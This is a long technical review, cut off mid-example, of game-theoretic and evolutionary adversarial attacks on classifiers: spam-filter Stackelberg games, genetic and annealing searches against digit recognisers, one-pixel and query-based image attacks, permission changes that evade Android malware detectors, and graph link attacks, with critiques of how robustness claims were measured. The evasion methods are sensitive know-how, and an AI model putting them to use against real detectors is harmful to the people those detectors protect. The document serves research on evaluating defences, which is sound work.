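The spammer's payoff has two peaks. The published answer is the lower one, and the other, near s = 7.5, is about eight times as high. The payoff dips only very slightly between them, to a minimum of 0.0195, but a search that takes small steps and accepts only improvements cannot cross the dip.

The second peak arises because the filter's best reply changes as the spam shifts. For small shifts, the owner does best by raising the boundary to follow the spam, up to about 6.9. For larger shifts, the two kinds of mail overlap so much that raising the boundary further blocks almost as much legitimate mail as spam. The best boundary therefore falls back towards 5.5, and most of the spam gets through. The spammer incurs a large penalty for the disguise, but the gain outweighs it.

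The defender's payoff is 1.84 out of a possible 2 at the published pair, but only 0.14 at the other peak, s = 7.5. The spammer's best strategy makes this feature nearly useless, yet someone reading the published row would conclude that it separates spam from legitimate mail well even against an adapting spammer.

Chance alone does not easily explain why the search missed a better shift. Any shift between about 4.1 and 8.8 beats the published one, and those shifts make up about half of the range from 0 to 9. If the first population had been ten shifts drawn evenly from the full range, the probability that none beat 0.0217 would be less than one in a thousand. The published result looks more like that of a search that started with only small shifts. Such a search would converge on 1.65, and the stopping rule would then end the run before a mutation could make the jump of about 2.5 needed to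 reach a better shift.

### The rows labelled 0.01

A further problem with the second row, where α = β = 0.01, is that the published payoff is 0.0175, but the spammer can get 0.785 by shifting the spam all the way to 9. The filter can then do nothing useful, so its best boundary is the one with no penalty, at 5.5, and 98.8% of spam gets through. Subtracting the spammer's penalty for the disguise, 0.01 × 81/4 = 0.2025, leaves the payoff of 0.785.

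A lower peak at a small shift can't explain this gap, because the spammer's payoff has no such peak with these weights. It rises from 0.022 at s = 1 to 0.120 at s = 5 and 0.384 at s = 8, so even a simple hill climb would end at s = 9.

The rows labelled 0.01 fit an α of about 0.03. With that value and β = 0.01, the payoff has a small peak of 0.0176 near s = 1.2, almost exactly the published figure. It then falls slightly below zero for shifts of 5 and 6 before rising again. The most likely explanation is therefore a wrong label in the table and the same failure as in the first row. Even with the label corrected, the published result is not an equilibrium, because a shift of 9 gives a payoff of 0.9878 − 0.6075 = 0.380, more than twenty times the published one.

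### When every reply is equally good

The table also has a row with α = β = 0, where neither the spammer's disguise nor the filter owner's moving of the boundary is penalised. For any shift s below 9, the best boundary is halfway between the two means, at (11 + s)/2, and the spammer's payoff is 1 − Φ((9 − s)/4). This payoff rises towards 0.5 as s approaches 9.

At s = 9 the two distributions are identical, so every boundary w blocks the same share of spam as of legitimate mail. This makes v zero for every w, so every w is a best response. But the spammer's payoff depends on which w the owner picks. It is 0.5 at w = 10, where half the spam gets through, and 0.988 at the original boundary of 5.5.

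If the boundary has to stay between those two values, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium gives the spammer 0.988 and the weak one gives 0.5. A program that computes the reply numerically will return whichever boundary its inner loop happens to reach, and the fitness of s = 9 will depend on that boundary. A single number in this row therefore means little without the tie-breaking rule.

Adding even a tiny penalty for moving the boundary breaks the tie in the spammer's favour, because 5.5 becomes the owner's only best response at s = 9. It also makes the share of spam delivered rise steeply near the end of the range. With β = 0.01, the share goes from 54% at s = 8 to 98% at s = 8.9, and the smaller β is, the narrower the range of shifts over which it rises. A search that samples few large shifts can easily miss this rise.

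### Two claims about the result

The shift of 7.5 in Liu and Chawla's own table is a counterexample to their claim that the algorithm always finds the equilibrium, because the spammer gains by moving there even after the filter makes its best reply. Their abstract more carefully calls the method a local search algorithm, which fairly describes the result in the first row.

They also claim that the equilibrium payoff is an upper limit on what any adversary can gain. This is correct for a true Stackelberg equilibrium if the filter's owner always makes the best reply, because no shift can then give the spammer more than the maximum of W. A local optimum gives no such guarantee, and in the first row the supposed limit of 0.0217 is about an eighth of what the spammer can get.

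Even the true maximum of the leader's payoff is a worst case for the owner only while the owner keeps retraining the filter. If the owner computes the published equilibrium and leaves the boundary fixed at 5.83, the spammer can choose the best shift against that boundary, about 6.25, for a payoff of 0.272. The same problem affects the correct equilibrium, where the owner replies to s = 7.5 with a boundary of 6.20. If that boundary stays fixed, the spammer can raise its payoff from 0.172 to 0.214 by reducing the shift to 6.5.

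### What restarts or a grid would change

Restarting the search from different places would have exposed the problem in the first row. A climb that starts above s = 3.25 goes up the higher hill, and 64% of the range lies above that point. With five independent starts drawn uniformly from the range, the chance that all of them end on the lower hill is less than 1%. Restarts help only if they start in different places. If every run begins among small shifts, they will all end at 1.65, and the matching results will look like evidence of convergence.

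A grid is simpler still for a game with one feature. Going from 0 to 9 in steps of 0.5 gives 19 shifts to test, including 7.5. For each shift, the inner loop could test every boundary from 1 to 10 in steps of 0.01, which makes about 17,000 evaluations of a short formula in all. A computer does that almost instantly, and the results show the payoff across the whole range of shifts, which a genetic algorithm doesn't provide.

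Grids become impractical when several features interact. With 20 features and 19 shifts for each, there are about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations. In the extended game that Naeimi Sadigh and colleagues describe, the features don't interact, because each has its own boundary and each player's payoff is the average of separate payoffs for each feature. The best shift for one feature therefore doesn't depend on the others, and 20 separate grids of 19 shifts would be enough. The case for a genetic algorithm is much stronger when one classifier combines all the features, because the game then doesn't split into a separate game for each feature.

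### Simulated annealing on a similar game

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, study a game with the same order of play but a more general attacker. In one example, malware sends spam from hijacked computers. A detector that counts outgoing emails works well at first, but the attacker responds by sending fewer. Sending almost none would avoid detection but earn nothing, while a very low detection threshold would flag too many innocent machines. The equilibrium is somewhere in between, and the defender has to decide whether the detector is still worth running there.

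The attacker chooses a transformation T of the malicious data, and the defender retrains the classifier in response. The attacker's gain W(T) is the average profit from malicious items that pass the retrained classifier, with blocked items counting as zero. With many features there is no usable formula for this average, so the researchers estimate it by Monte Carlo sampling. They generate many transformed items, check which ones the classifier passes, and average the profits. Their inner loop therefore includes training a classifier and estimating the attacker's gain against it, with some random error.

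For the outer loop they propose simulated annealing, which works on one candidate at a time instead of a population. At each step it tries a random neighbour of the current transformation and accepts it if the gain is higher. If the gain is lower, it still accepts the neighbour with probability

exp((W_new − W_current)/temperature).

The temperature starts high and falls during the run, so the search accepts losses freely at first and hardly any later. In the spam game with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the drop from the lower peak to the floor of the valley is 0.0022. Annealing would accept a step that size about 80% of the time at a temperature of 0.01, and about 1% of the time at 0.0005. A run that starts hot enough can therefore leave the peak at 1.65, where the stopping rule would have ended the genetic algorithm's run.

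Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also cite a theorem that annealing converges to a global optimum for any bounded payoff function if the temperature falls at a suitable rate. The proof covers only finite sets of options, so for continuous transformations they suggest searching a very fine grid and accepting an approximate answer. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, a later summary of this work, Kantarcıoğlu and Xi add that the search settles at the optimum when the computation budget is unlimited. Their algorithm multiplies the temperature by a fixed factor each round and stops at a set minimum. Each run therefore ends after finitely many steps, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will have found the best transformation by then.

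Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues mostly avoided annealing because it took too long. They say it performed as well as expected in tests, but give no details. For their main experiments with one feature, they searched a fine grid exhaustively, which makes those equilibria more trustworthy than the ones from the spam game.

For problems with several features, they used a shortcut that maximises a simpler gain for each feature separately. They compared it with the exact answer in two-feature examples. In one, the shortcut came close, with a gain of 0.2465 against a true maximum of 0.2519. In another, it chose a multiplier of 4.1 for the first feature when the best was 7, and found a gain of 0.0673 against a true maximum of 0.1124. The shortcut put the classifier's error rate at 3.4%, but the rate at the true equilibrium was 5.6%. Both underestimates make the attacker look weaker than it is, as in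 the spam game.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give an example in which most searches would miss the attacker's best option. Both classes follow normal distributions, and multiplying the malicious data by exactly 0.6 makes the two distributions identical. With the costs they chose, the classifier then passes everything and the attacker's gain is 1. At multipliers slightly above 0.6, the classifier can still separate the classes slightly, and a recalculation from their parameters gives a gain of about 0.68. The gain therefore jumps at a single point, which a random search will almost never hit. They acknowledge this and argue that a nearby answer is still informative because it shows the direction in which the attacker will move the data. That is reasonable for planning a defence, but the error rate at the nearby answer is far below the rate at exactly 0.6.

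This example also depends on a tie, because at 0.6 the classifier does equally well by blocking everything or passing everything. When the attacker has several equally good transformations, Kantarcioglu and Xi recommend running a stochastic search several times and looking at the defender's best and worst payoffs among the equilibria it finds.

The main purpose of this work was to choose which features a classifier should use. In a simple test with three candidates, the researchers gave the attacker a different cost for changing each one. Before any manipulation, the third feature separates the classes best, with an error rate that works out at about 7%. But the attacker can change it at no cost, and at equilibrium its error rises to 23%. The second feature's error rises from about 11% to 13%, which makes it the best choice even though the first has a higher manipulation cost. This ranking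 depends on finding the attacker's best transformation for each feature. If the search had stopped at a weak local optimum for the third feature, that feature could still have looked best.

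## Genetic search against neural networks and the meaning of convergence

In Liu and Chawla's spam game, the defender's reply was a single number. When the defender is a neural network, each reply requires a full training run, and a nested search needs one for every candidate. Chivukula and Liu (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning Models with Multiple Adversaries*, applied the game to image recognition and reduced the computation by retraining the network only once per generation. They and an earlier conference paper on the same game, *Adversarial learning games with deep learning models* (2017), report that the search ends in a Nash equilibrium, but showing this requires more evidence than the search having stopped improving.

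### A game over handwritten digits

The defender trains a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, to tell two handwritten digits apart, with the lower digit as the positive class. The attacker moves first. It chooses α, a pattern of changes to pixel values, and adds it to the images so that the network mistakes, say, a 7 for a 9. The attacker knows the average image of the positive class and can measure the network's error, but has no access to the network's layers or loss function.

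The attacker's payoff, which is also the fitness in the genetic algorithm, is

u(α, w) = 1 + λ·error(α, w) − cost(α).

Here w stands for the network's weights. The error is 1 − recall, where recall is the share of positive images that the network still labels correctly after the manipulation. The cost is the length of α, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The weight λ is 10 in most of the experiments. The constant 1 is there to keep the fitness positive, because the algorithm uses fitness values as sampling weights. The game is constant-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

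The attacker's cost depends on how the pixel values are scaled. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, changing each value by 1 would cost about 55, while the error term can never exceed 10. The attacker would then do best to leave the images almost unchanged, so the experiments presumably measured the cost on rescaled pixels.

### How the search alters its candidates

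The first population consists of random patterns around the average positive image. Crossover swaps a rectangle of pixels between two candidates, and mutation changes randomly chosen pixels by random amounts of up to 50 in either direction.

In each generation, the algorithm selects half of the population, favouring fitter candidates, and alters that half by crossover and mutation. The other half passes into the next generation unchanged. Unlike an ordinary genetic algorithm, it never removes candidates for being weak, and it is most likely to overwrite the fittest. The text and the pseudocode both describe the selection step this way. If the program did the same, nothing pushed the population towards stronger attacks, and the best result came mostly from trying many random patterns.

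### One retraining per generation

The main loop runs as follows:

1. Train the network on clean images and score every candidate α against it.
2. Take the candidate with the highest payoff and retrain the network on images that carry it.
3. Produce a new population and score it against the retrained network.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the payoff stops increasing or the run reaches its limit.

Chivukula and Liu's algorithm therefore computes each candidate's fitness as its payoff against the current network. Their equations instead define fitness as W(α) = u(α, w(α)), the payoff against a network retrained for that candidate, which is what a nested search would compute.

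The two can rank attacks differently. Suppose that two manipulations cost the same and cause these errors:

| Manipulation | Error on the current network | Error after the network retrains on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 30% |

The algorithm picks A. A Stackelberg leader would pick B, because the defender will have retrained by the time the attack counts.

The shortcut saves a lot of computation. Chivukula and Liu found populations of 3,000 and 9,000 the most suitable, and their runs took at most 20 generations. Over 20 generations with 3,000 candidates, their method needs about 20 training runs, while a nested search would need 60,000, which would take about six weeks at a minute each.

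The result is a sequence in which the attacker and the network take turns responding to each other's latest version. If the sequence settles on a fixed pair and each is a best response to the other, that pair is a Nash equilibrium, but the sequence is not guaranteed to settle. For general bilevel problems, *Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value Function Approximation* (2026) also describes the related method of updating both players simultaneously as unsuitable.

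### Two lines that appear to contradict the text

Chivukula and Liu write that the game ends when the attacker's payoff stops increasing, but their printed algorithm continues the loop only if the payoff has changed by less than 0.0001 since the last generation. The stored payoff starts at zero and the fitness is meant to be positive, so a program that followed the printed test would normally exit in the first generation, before any crossover or mutation. Chivukula and Liu report runs of up to 20 generations, which suggests that the inequality is reversed in print.

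The printed test uses the absolute change in payoff, so even if reversed, it would continue after a large fall, whereas the rule in the text would stop. Falls are likely because the network has just retrained on the previous best attack. The threshold is also very small. If the program measures recall on 7,000 images, one more misclassified image changes the payoff by 10/7,000, or about 0.0014, which is fourteen times the threshold.

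The other discrepancy is in the fitness function. The equation rewards the attacker for 1 − recall, but the pseudocode multiplies λ by recall. Taken literally, the pseudocode rewards manipulations that the network classifies correctly. The reported attacks lower the network's scores, so the experiments probably used the equation. Only the original code could confirm either point.

### The reported scores

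The experiments used eight pairs of digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with roughly 6,300 to 7,900 images of each digit. The scores are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of images labelled positive that are positive) and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. Chivukula and Liu also ran the game with simulated annealing in place of the genetic algorithm.

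| Digits | Search | Original network, clean images | Original network, manipulated images | Retrained network, manipulated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | genetic | 0.870 | 0.702 | 0.909 |
| 2 and 8 | annealing | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.937 |
| 4 and 9 | genetic | 0.819 | 0.635 | 0.919 |
| 4 and 9 | annealing | 0.958 | 0.709 | 0.935 |
| 7 and 9 | genetic | 0.800 | 0.655 | 0.999 |
| 7 and 9 | annealing | 0.818 | 0.618 | 0.999 |
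| Mean of all eight pairs | genetic | 0.894 | 0.585 | 0.920 |
| Mean of all eight pairs | annealing | 0.917 | 0.630 | 0.956 |

The manipulations clearly reduce the original network's performance, even on test images that the search did not use. Chivukula and Liu conclude that the genetic attacks are better than the annealing attacks, but the evidence is thin. The mean score drops by 0.31 under the genetic attack and by 0.29 under annealing, while the clean scores for the digits 4 and 9, measured without any attack, differ by 0.14 between the two sets of runs.

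The two searches also involve different games. In the printed annealing algorithm, the network trains only once, at the start, and does not adapt during the run. The temperature falls from 1,000 to about 6 over eleven stages of 50 candidates each. Even at the last stage, the search would accept a loss of 1 in payoff, equivalent to ten percentage points of recall, about 85% of the time. It is therefore close to a random walk that keeps a record of the best candidate found.

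In another experiment, five attackers each play a separate game against the network, and the researchers pool their manipulations, which they describe as a stronger attack than a single player's. However, the network trained on the original images has a mean score of 0.647 under five genetic attackers and 0.585 under one, probably because the pooled test set averages over the five manipulations instead of using the most damaging one.

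### A stalled search, a best response and an equilibrium

When a run stops, we know only that the payoff did not rise in the last generation. The final manipulation α* is a best response only if no other manipulation does better against the final network w*, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium only if w* is also a best response to α*. Chivukula and Liu partly acknowledge this gap when they write that their solution is a global optimum for the attacker in the best case and a local one in the worst case, so in the worst case they have not found an equilibrium.

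The game as written has a Nash equilibrium, but it is useless. The attacker's payoff depends only on mistakes in the positive class, and the game is constant-sum, so the defender can do no better than a network that labels every image positive. Recall is then 1 whatever the attacker does. Manipulating images would only lower the attacker's payoff, so the attacker's best response is to leave them alone. The network in the experiments doesn't learn to do this because its training also penalises mistakes on the negative class. The defender is therefore maximising a different payoff from the one in the equations, and the game is no longer constant-sum.

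### Testing on the manipulation used for training

The main evidence that the defender is secure is the last column of the table. Chivukula and Liu get those scores by retraining the network on training images that carry α* and testing it on other images that carry the same α*. The scores show that the network can handle a known manipulation on new digits, but not how it would handle a new manipulation aimed at the retrained network.

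Some of the scores may reflect the network learning to detect the pattern α* rather than robustness. If only the positive images carry α*, as the description of the attack suggests, its presence reveals the class. That would explain how the retrained network scored 0.999 on manipulated 7s and 9s when the original scored only 0.800 on clean ones.

A small example shows how badly such a test can mislead. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear classifier against an attacker who can shift each feature by up to ε. Suppose the only feature is 0.3 for positive examples and −0.3 for negative ones, and ε is 0.5. A classifier with a positive weight on this feature gets every unperturbed example right.

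The attacker lowers the feature by 0.5 for positive examples and raises it by 0.5 for negative ones. Positive examples are now at −0.2 and negative ones at 0.2, so every prediction is wrong. The classifier retrains, its weight turns negative, and it classifies every manipulated example correctly. The attacker then reverses the shift, which puts positive examples at 0.8 and negative ones at −0.8, so every prediction is wrong again. Retraining makes the weight positive, and the sequence starts over.

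Each retrained classifier scores perfectly on the manipulation it trained on and fails completely on the next one, so the attacker's payoff is 100% error in every round. A rule that stops the run when the payoff no longer increases would therefore end it in the second round and report convergence.

Balcan and colleagues prove that alternating best responses never converge when enough features are weak in this way and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. The game still has a Nash equilibrium, in which the classifier gives the weak features no weight. They also analyse a nested version with the defender as leader. Because the classifier is linear, the attacker's best reply has a formula, which they substitute into the classifier's loss. Training then evaluates each set of weights against the worst attack on those weights. The resulting classifier also ignores the weak features.

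A direct test of Chivukula and Liu's claim would be to freeze the retrained network and run a new attacker search against it from several different starting populations. Any manipulation with a higher payoff than α* would disprove the equilibrium. A check that needs no new runs would be to compare the final payoffs from the existing ones. They report that different parameter settings lead to different manipulations. In a constant-sum game, all Nash equilibria give the attacker the same payoff, so if each run had found one, the final payoffs should agree. The paper reports F1 scores instead of payoffs, so it is unclear whether they do.

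### When the best score is partly luck

Even a thorough search can mislead if its fitness scores are noisy. Suppose that a population contains 100 equally good manipulations, each of which would reduce the network's recall to exactly 0.5 on an unlimited supply of images. The program scores each one on its own random sample of 200 positive images. The standard error of each measured recall is

√(0.5 × 0.5/200) ≈ 0.035.

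The lowest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard errors below the mean. The candidate that looks best for the attacker will therefore show a recall of about 0.41 when its true recall is 0.5. With λ = 10, this difference of 0.09 makes its payoff too high by almost 0.9. This selection bias arises even though each score is unbiased on its own, because choosing the best score favours candidates whose errors made them look better.

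Larger populations increase the bias. With 3,000 equally good candidates and the same samples, the winner would look about 0.125 better than it is. Halving the bias takes four times as many images. Scoring all candidates on the same images also reduces it, to the extent that the candidates fool the network on the same images.

The bias can also make a run stop too early. After a lucky score in one generation, equally good candidates in the next will usually score lower, so the run ends at an apparent peak that is only noise. The bias can also inflate measured exploitability, because a noisy search for best responses can produce an apparent gain even at an exact equilibrium. The remedy in both cases is to score the winner again on new data and use only the new score.

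The bias from choosing the luckiest candidate is probably small in Chivukula and Liu's main results. If the program used all of the roughly 7,000 images of a digit, the standard error of recall would be at most 0.006, and the best of 3,000 candidates would look at most about 0.02 better than it is. The published scores also come from separate test images. The bias is a greater concern in their choice of population size and other parameters, which they based on test scores. They describe the network's score under attack as "periodically decreasing" as the population grows, with low points at 3,000, 8,000 and 9,000. A genetic algorithm has no obvious reason to behave that way, and random variation between runs is a simpler explanation. If so, choosing the settings with the lowest scores exaggerates the strength of the attack.

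### Attacks through a compressed image

Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021) drop the genetic algorithm in the successor to this work, *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The attacker changes the code, a list of means and a list of variances, and uses the rebuilt image as the attack. A typical code has 50 means and 50 variances, so the attacker adjusts 100 numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

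The attacker's payoff is the network's error minus λ times the size of the changes to the code. The game is now variable-sum because each player has its own cost. However, Chivukula and colleagues give no formula for the defender's cost of retraining and leave calculating it to future work. Without the defender's payoff, the search cannot check whether the defender is playing a best response.

The search adjusts one element of the code at a time and alternates between the means and the variances. The researchers call the inner procedure simulated annealing, but the version printed in the paper has no temperature parameter. The procedure keeps changes that raise the payoff, allows one jump when the payoff falls but the error rises, and gradually shrinks its steps. As before, it scores every candidate against the current network, which retrains only between rounds.

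The paper's text puts the equilibrium at the point where the attacker's payoff starts to fall, but the printed algorithm exits when the payoff has risen and the network's error exceeds a threshold of 15, apparently in per cent. A comment on that line reads "Nash equilibrium achieved". Exceeding the threshold shows only that the attack has reached a target, and the attacker may still have a better option. The algorithm also exits before retraining the network, so the run ends before the defender has responded to the successful attack. If the defender can still lower the error by retraining, the game is not at equilibrium, and retraining worked well in these experiments. On a test set of clean and manipulated images, it reduced the original network's error from 10.0% to 6.4% for 2s disguised as 8s, and from 54.7% to 5.1% for 3s disguised as 8s.

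The same experiments also test the earlier defence against an attack it had not seen. On digits, networks trained on the manipulations from the 2019 genetic search had error rates of 26% to 29% under the new attack, and those trained on the annealing manipulations did about the same. The newly retrained networks had error rates of 4% to 6%. On photographs of celebrities, error rates were 22% to 100% for networks trained on the genetic manipulations and 10% to 27% for the newly retrained networks.

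This is strong evidence against the 2019 claim that the retrained network is robust to later manipulations. It doesn't directly refute the claimed equilibrium, because the new attacker works with codes and can make changes that the old game may not have allowed. The comparison also favours the new networks, which had trained on the same manipulations used to test them.

### Other searches for the defender

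Related work moves the search to the defender's side. The thesis *Adversarial training for machine learning classifiers against multiple adversaries* keeps the Stackelberg game but weights some training examples more heavily than others, and tunes the training settings by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. It then extends the method to a Bayesian game, in which the defender is uncertain which type of attacker it faces.

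*ResNet-GA* again uses a genetic algorithm, this time to design the defender's network. It evolves the building blocks of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, to suit each dataset and type of attack. If the attacks stay fixed while the designs evolve, the search can at most find a best response to those attacks.

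## Evolved attacks as approximate best responses

The networks that Chivukula and Liu retrained did badly against a later attack, because the original search had covered only some of the attacker's options. Searching for the attacker's best option is a simpler problem than solving the whole game. The defender's strategy d stays fixed, and the attacker tries to reach

V(d) = max_a u(a, d),

the payoff of a best response. Dong and colleagues describe robust training in the same terms: the defender minimises the loss under the worst attack, and an attack procedure approximates that worst case.

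In most of the studies below, the payoff is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs whose altered versions fool the model. The attacker can alter each input separately, so an attack on 1,000 images consists of 1,000 independent searches.

### Changing one pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, encoded each candidate attack as only five numbers, two for a pixel's position and three for its new colour. They attacked three networks that sort CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 photographs, into ten classes. Fitness was the probability the network gave to the attacker's chosen class, so the attacker needed the network's confidence scores but not its gradients.

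The search used differential evolution with 400 candidates and at most 100 generations. Each new candidate competes only with its own parent, which helps keep the population diverse. Successful attacks took an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations, depending on the network.

The reported success rates of 68.7%, 72.9% and 63.5% come from a version of the test set with unexplained distortions, and they include images that the networks had misclassified before any attack. On the original test set, counting only correctly classified images, the rates were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reused the search settings and also counted only correctly classified images.

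Su and colleagues also tried random pixels on the distorted images, which fooled the three networks 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of the time. Evolution therefore made a large difference on the third network and a smaller one on the other two. The comparison may be unfair to random search, because the text gives both methods 80,000 evaluations but describes the random search as 100 attempts per image.

One-pixel attacks are unusual because an exact best response is feasible to compute. Each image has 32 × 32 × 256³ possible changes, or about 17 billion. A program that classified 100,000 images a second could test them all in two days. If none succeeded, the image would be safe from every one-pixel attack, though not from larger changes. Su and colleagues cite an earlier local search that fooled one type of network on 97.9% of images by changing about 33 pixels.

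### Changing the whole image on a query budget

If the attacker can change every pixel slightly, nobody can test all the options. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, encoded a candidate as a complete image, with each pixel value kept within a fixed distance of the original. The fitness of a candidate x was

log P(target | x) − log P(any other class | x),

which rises as the network becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen class. Every evaluation costs a query, so the population had only six candidates. Larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but needed more queries overall. The search gave up after 100,000 queries on small images and 1,000,000 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

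| Images | Gradient attack with full access | GenAttack | GenAttack's median queries | ZOO | ZOO's median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 100% | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

ZOO is an earlier black-box attack that estimates the gradient by slightly changing pixel values and comparing the outputs. GenAttack has a large advantage over ZOO, but two newer gradient-estimation methods needed only 13,099 and 14,737 queries on ImageNet. The medians also leave out failed searches, which used the whole budget.

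On CIFAR-10, the genetic search failed on 3.5% of the 1,000 test images, while the gradient attack succeeded on all of them at distortion the paper describes as equivalent. An evaluator using only the genetic search would have counted about 35 vulnerable images as safe.

These results are dated, since their success rates were measured on networks from before 2019. Dong and colleagues describe a later shift from searches that need confidence scores to ones, such as SparseEvo and EvoIBA, that need only the predicted label.

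### Changing a malicious app

*Breaking the Anti-Malware* (Rathore, B and colleagues, 2023) attacked thirteen Android malware detectors that classify an app by the permissions it requests. The data covered 5,560 malicious and 5,721 harmless apps. A candidate was a malicious app's list of permissions with at most five changes. Its fitness was 0.5 − q, where q is the detector's probability that the app is malicious, so a positive value meant the app had evaded detection. The search stopped when it found a candidate with positive fitness. If it reached the generation limit without finding one, it marked the app "not evaded".

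On average, the search got 97.48% of the malicious apps past a detector, and the detectors' mean accuracy fell from 94.87% to 50.31%. The high success rate may be due to changes that evade these detectors being common, rather than to a strong search. One passage of the paper sets q to 0 or 1 according to the detector's verdict. If the program did the same, every failed candidate had a fitness of −0.5, so selection could not favour one candidate over another until one succeeded.

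The search also has to produce something an attacker can use. Rathore and colleagues describe their changes as preserving the app's behaviour, but their search alters a list of features, not the app itself. A sandbox test like the one in the AIMED malware system would check the altered app, but each evaluation would take more computing time.

### Changing the links in a graph

A graph neural network can classify items partly by how they are linked. In a citation network, for example, it predicts each paper's subject partly from the citations between papers. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can add or remove a small share of the links around the papers under attack.

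EvA stores only the links to change, because a string with one bit for every possible link would be far too long for a large network. Each candidate's length equals the attacker's budget, so no candidate can exceed it. Fitness is the model's accuracy on the papers under attack, which the search tries to lower. EvA also restricts mutation to links that touch those papers and skips papers that the model already misclassifies.

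They measured how much each choice mattered on a citation network called CoraML, with a budget of 15% of the links:

| Version of the genetic search | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Baseline, similar to a genetic attack from 2018 | 75.1% |
| With the improved mutation | 65.3% |
| With accuracy as the fitness | 44.4% |
| With both | 37.7% |

The baseline used cross-entropy as its fitness function. Cross-entropy is a standard training loss that keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so a search that maximises it can waste changes on papers that are already misclassified. An evaluator who used only the baseline would have estimated the model's accuracy under attack at twice the figure that the full search reached.

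Accuracy does not work as the fitness function when the attacker targets a single paper, because it can only be 0 or 1. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that a genetic algorithm is then practically equivalent to random search. For single targets, they used a smooth score that measures how close the model is to changing its prediction.

### What a found attack proves

If a search returns the attack â, then

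u(â, d) ≤ V(d),

because no attack can beat the best response. The attacker can therefore get at least u(â, d) against this defence, however crude the search was. As with measured exploitability, a failed search gives no limit in the other direction.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true worst case and the measured one, written here as V(d) − u(â, d). A defence can score well because few attacks work or because its obscurity is high, and the score alone does not show which.

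Ordinary testing can similarly miss rare faults. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker searching for it may find it quickly.

Running several attacks can raise the lower bound, especially if the evaluator keeps the strongest result for each input. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 60 of a hundred and another on images 41 to 100. Each succeeds on 60% of the images, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on all of them. Combining attacks only helps if they differ, and Carlini and colleagues warn against counting several nearly identical methods as a varied test.

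An upper bound requires either an exhaustive test, as with single pixels, or a mathematical proof. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but in 2019 most practical techniques required networks designed for the purpose. The proofs also usually covered only a specific set of inputs and gave no guarantee for other inputs.

Without a proof, what a failed search shows depends on how thorough the search was. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the unit used to measure search effort, the total budget, the stopping condition and the number of independent runs. Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing whether the budget was large enough by doubling the number of iterations, which should not raise the success rate.

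### Evolutionary and gradient-based search on the same target

An attacker with full access to a smooth model usually does better with gradients, because they show how to change every pixel at once. The CIFAR-10 results above fit this pattern, and so does a test by Uesato and colleagues on an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacks against itself. A gradient attack reduced the network's accuracy to 47%, and a gradient-free attack reduced it to 51%. The gradient-free attack succeeded and the gradient attack failed for only 0.2% of images.

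SPSA, the gradient-free method in that test, shifts all pixels of one image by small random amounts and estimates a slope from the differences in output. It is not a genetic algorithm, but it also relies on actual changes in the output instead of a calculated derivative. Uesato and colleagues also tried an evolution strategy and considered the choice of gradient-free method relatively unimportant.

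On graphs, the ranking reverses, and evolved attacks do better than gradient attacks. A link is either present or absent, but a gradient attack has to treat it as a fraction between 0 and 1 and then round the result. The gradient also measures the effect of changing each link separately, although the effect of one change can depend on another. Suppose that adding either of two links alone lowers the attacker's payoff by 1, but adding both raises it by 3. A method that evaluates each link separately will reject both, but a genetic algorithm's population may contain a candidate that has the pair.

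Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than PRBCD, the best earlier gradient attack. The gap varied with the dataset and the budget. On a network of computer products, accuracy was 77.3% under PRBCD and 72.9% under EvA when the attacker could change 1% of the links, and 62.0% and 60.1% when the attacker could change 10%.

When the attacker had a single target on CoraML, PRBCD did better with one changed link and EvA did better with two or more, which fits the explanation about combinations. With up to ten changes, PRBCD failed on 16 papers and EvA on only 2, so for at least 14 of the papers on which PRBCD failed, a successful attack existed that its search missed.

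EvA also improved with a larger population or more generations, while PRBCD gained little from extra computation. EvA needs many evaluations, which the paper acknowledges may be unrealistic for someone attacking another party's system, but an evaluator who owns the model does not face this limit.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can stop gradient attacks without removing any successful attack. Suppose that a spam filter blocks a message when its suspicion score is 0.5 or more, and that adding x lines of harmless text gives a score of

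s(x) = 0.9 − 0.05x, for x between 0 and 12.

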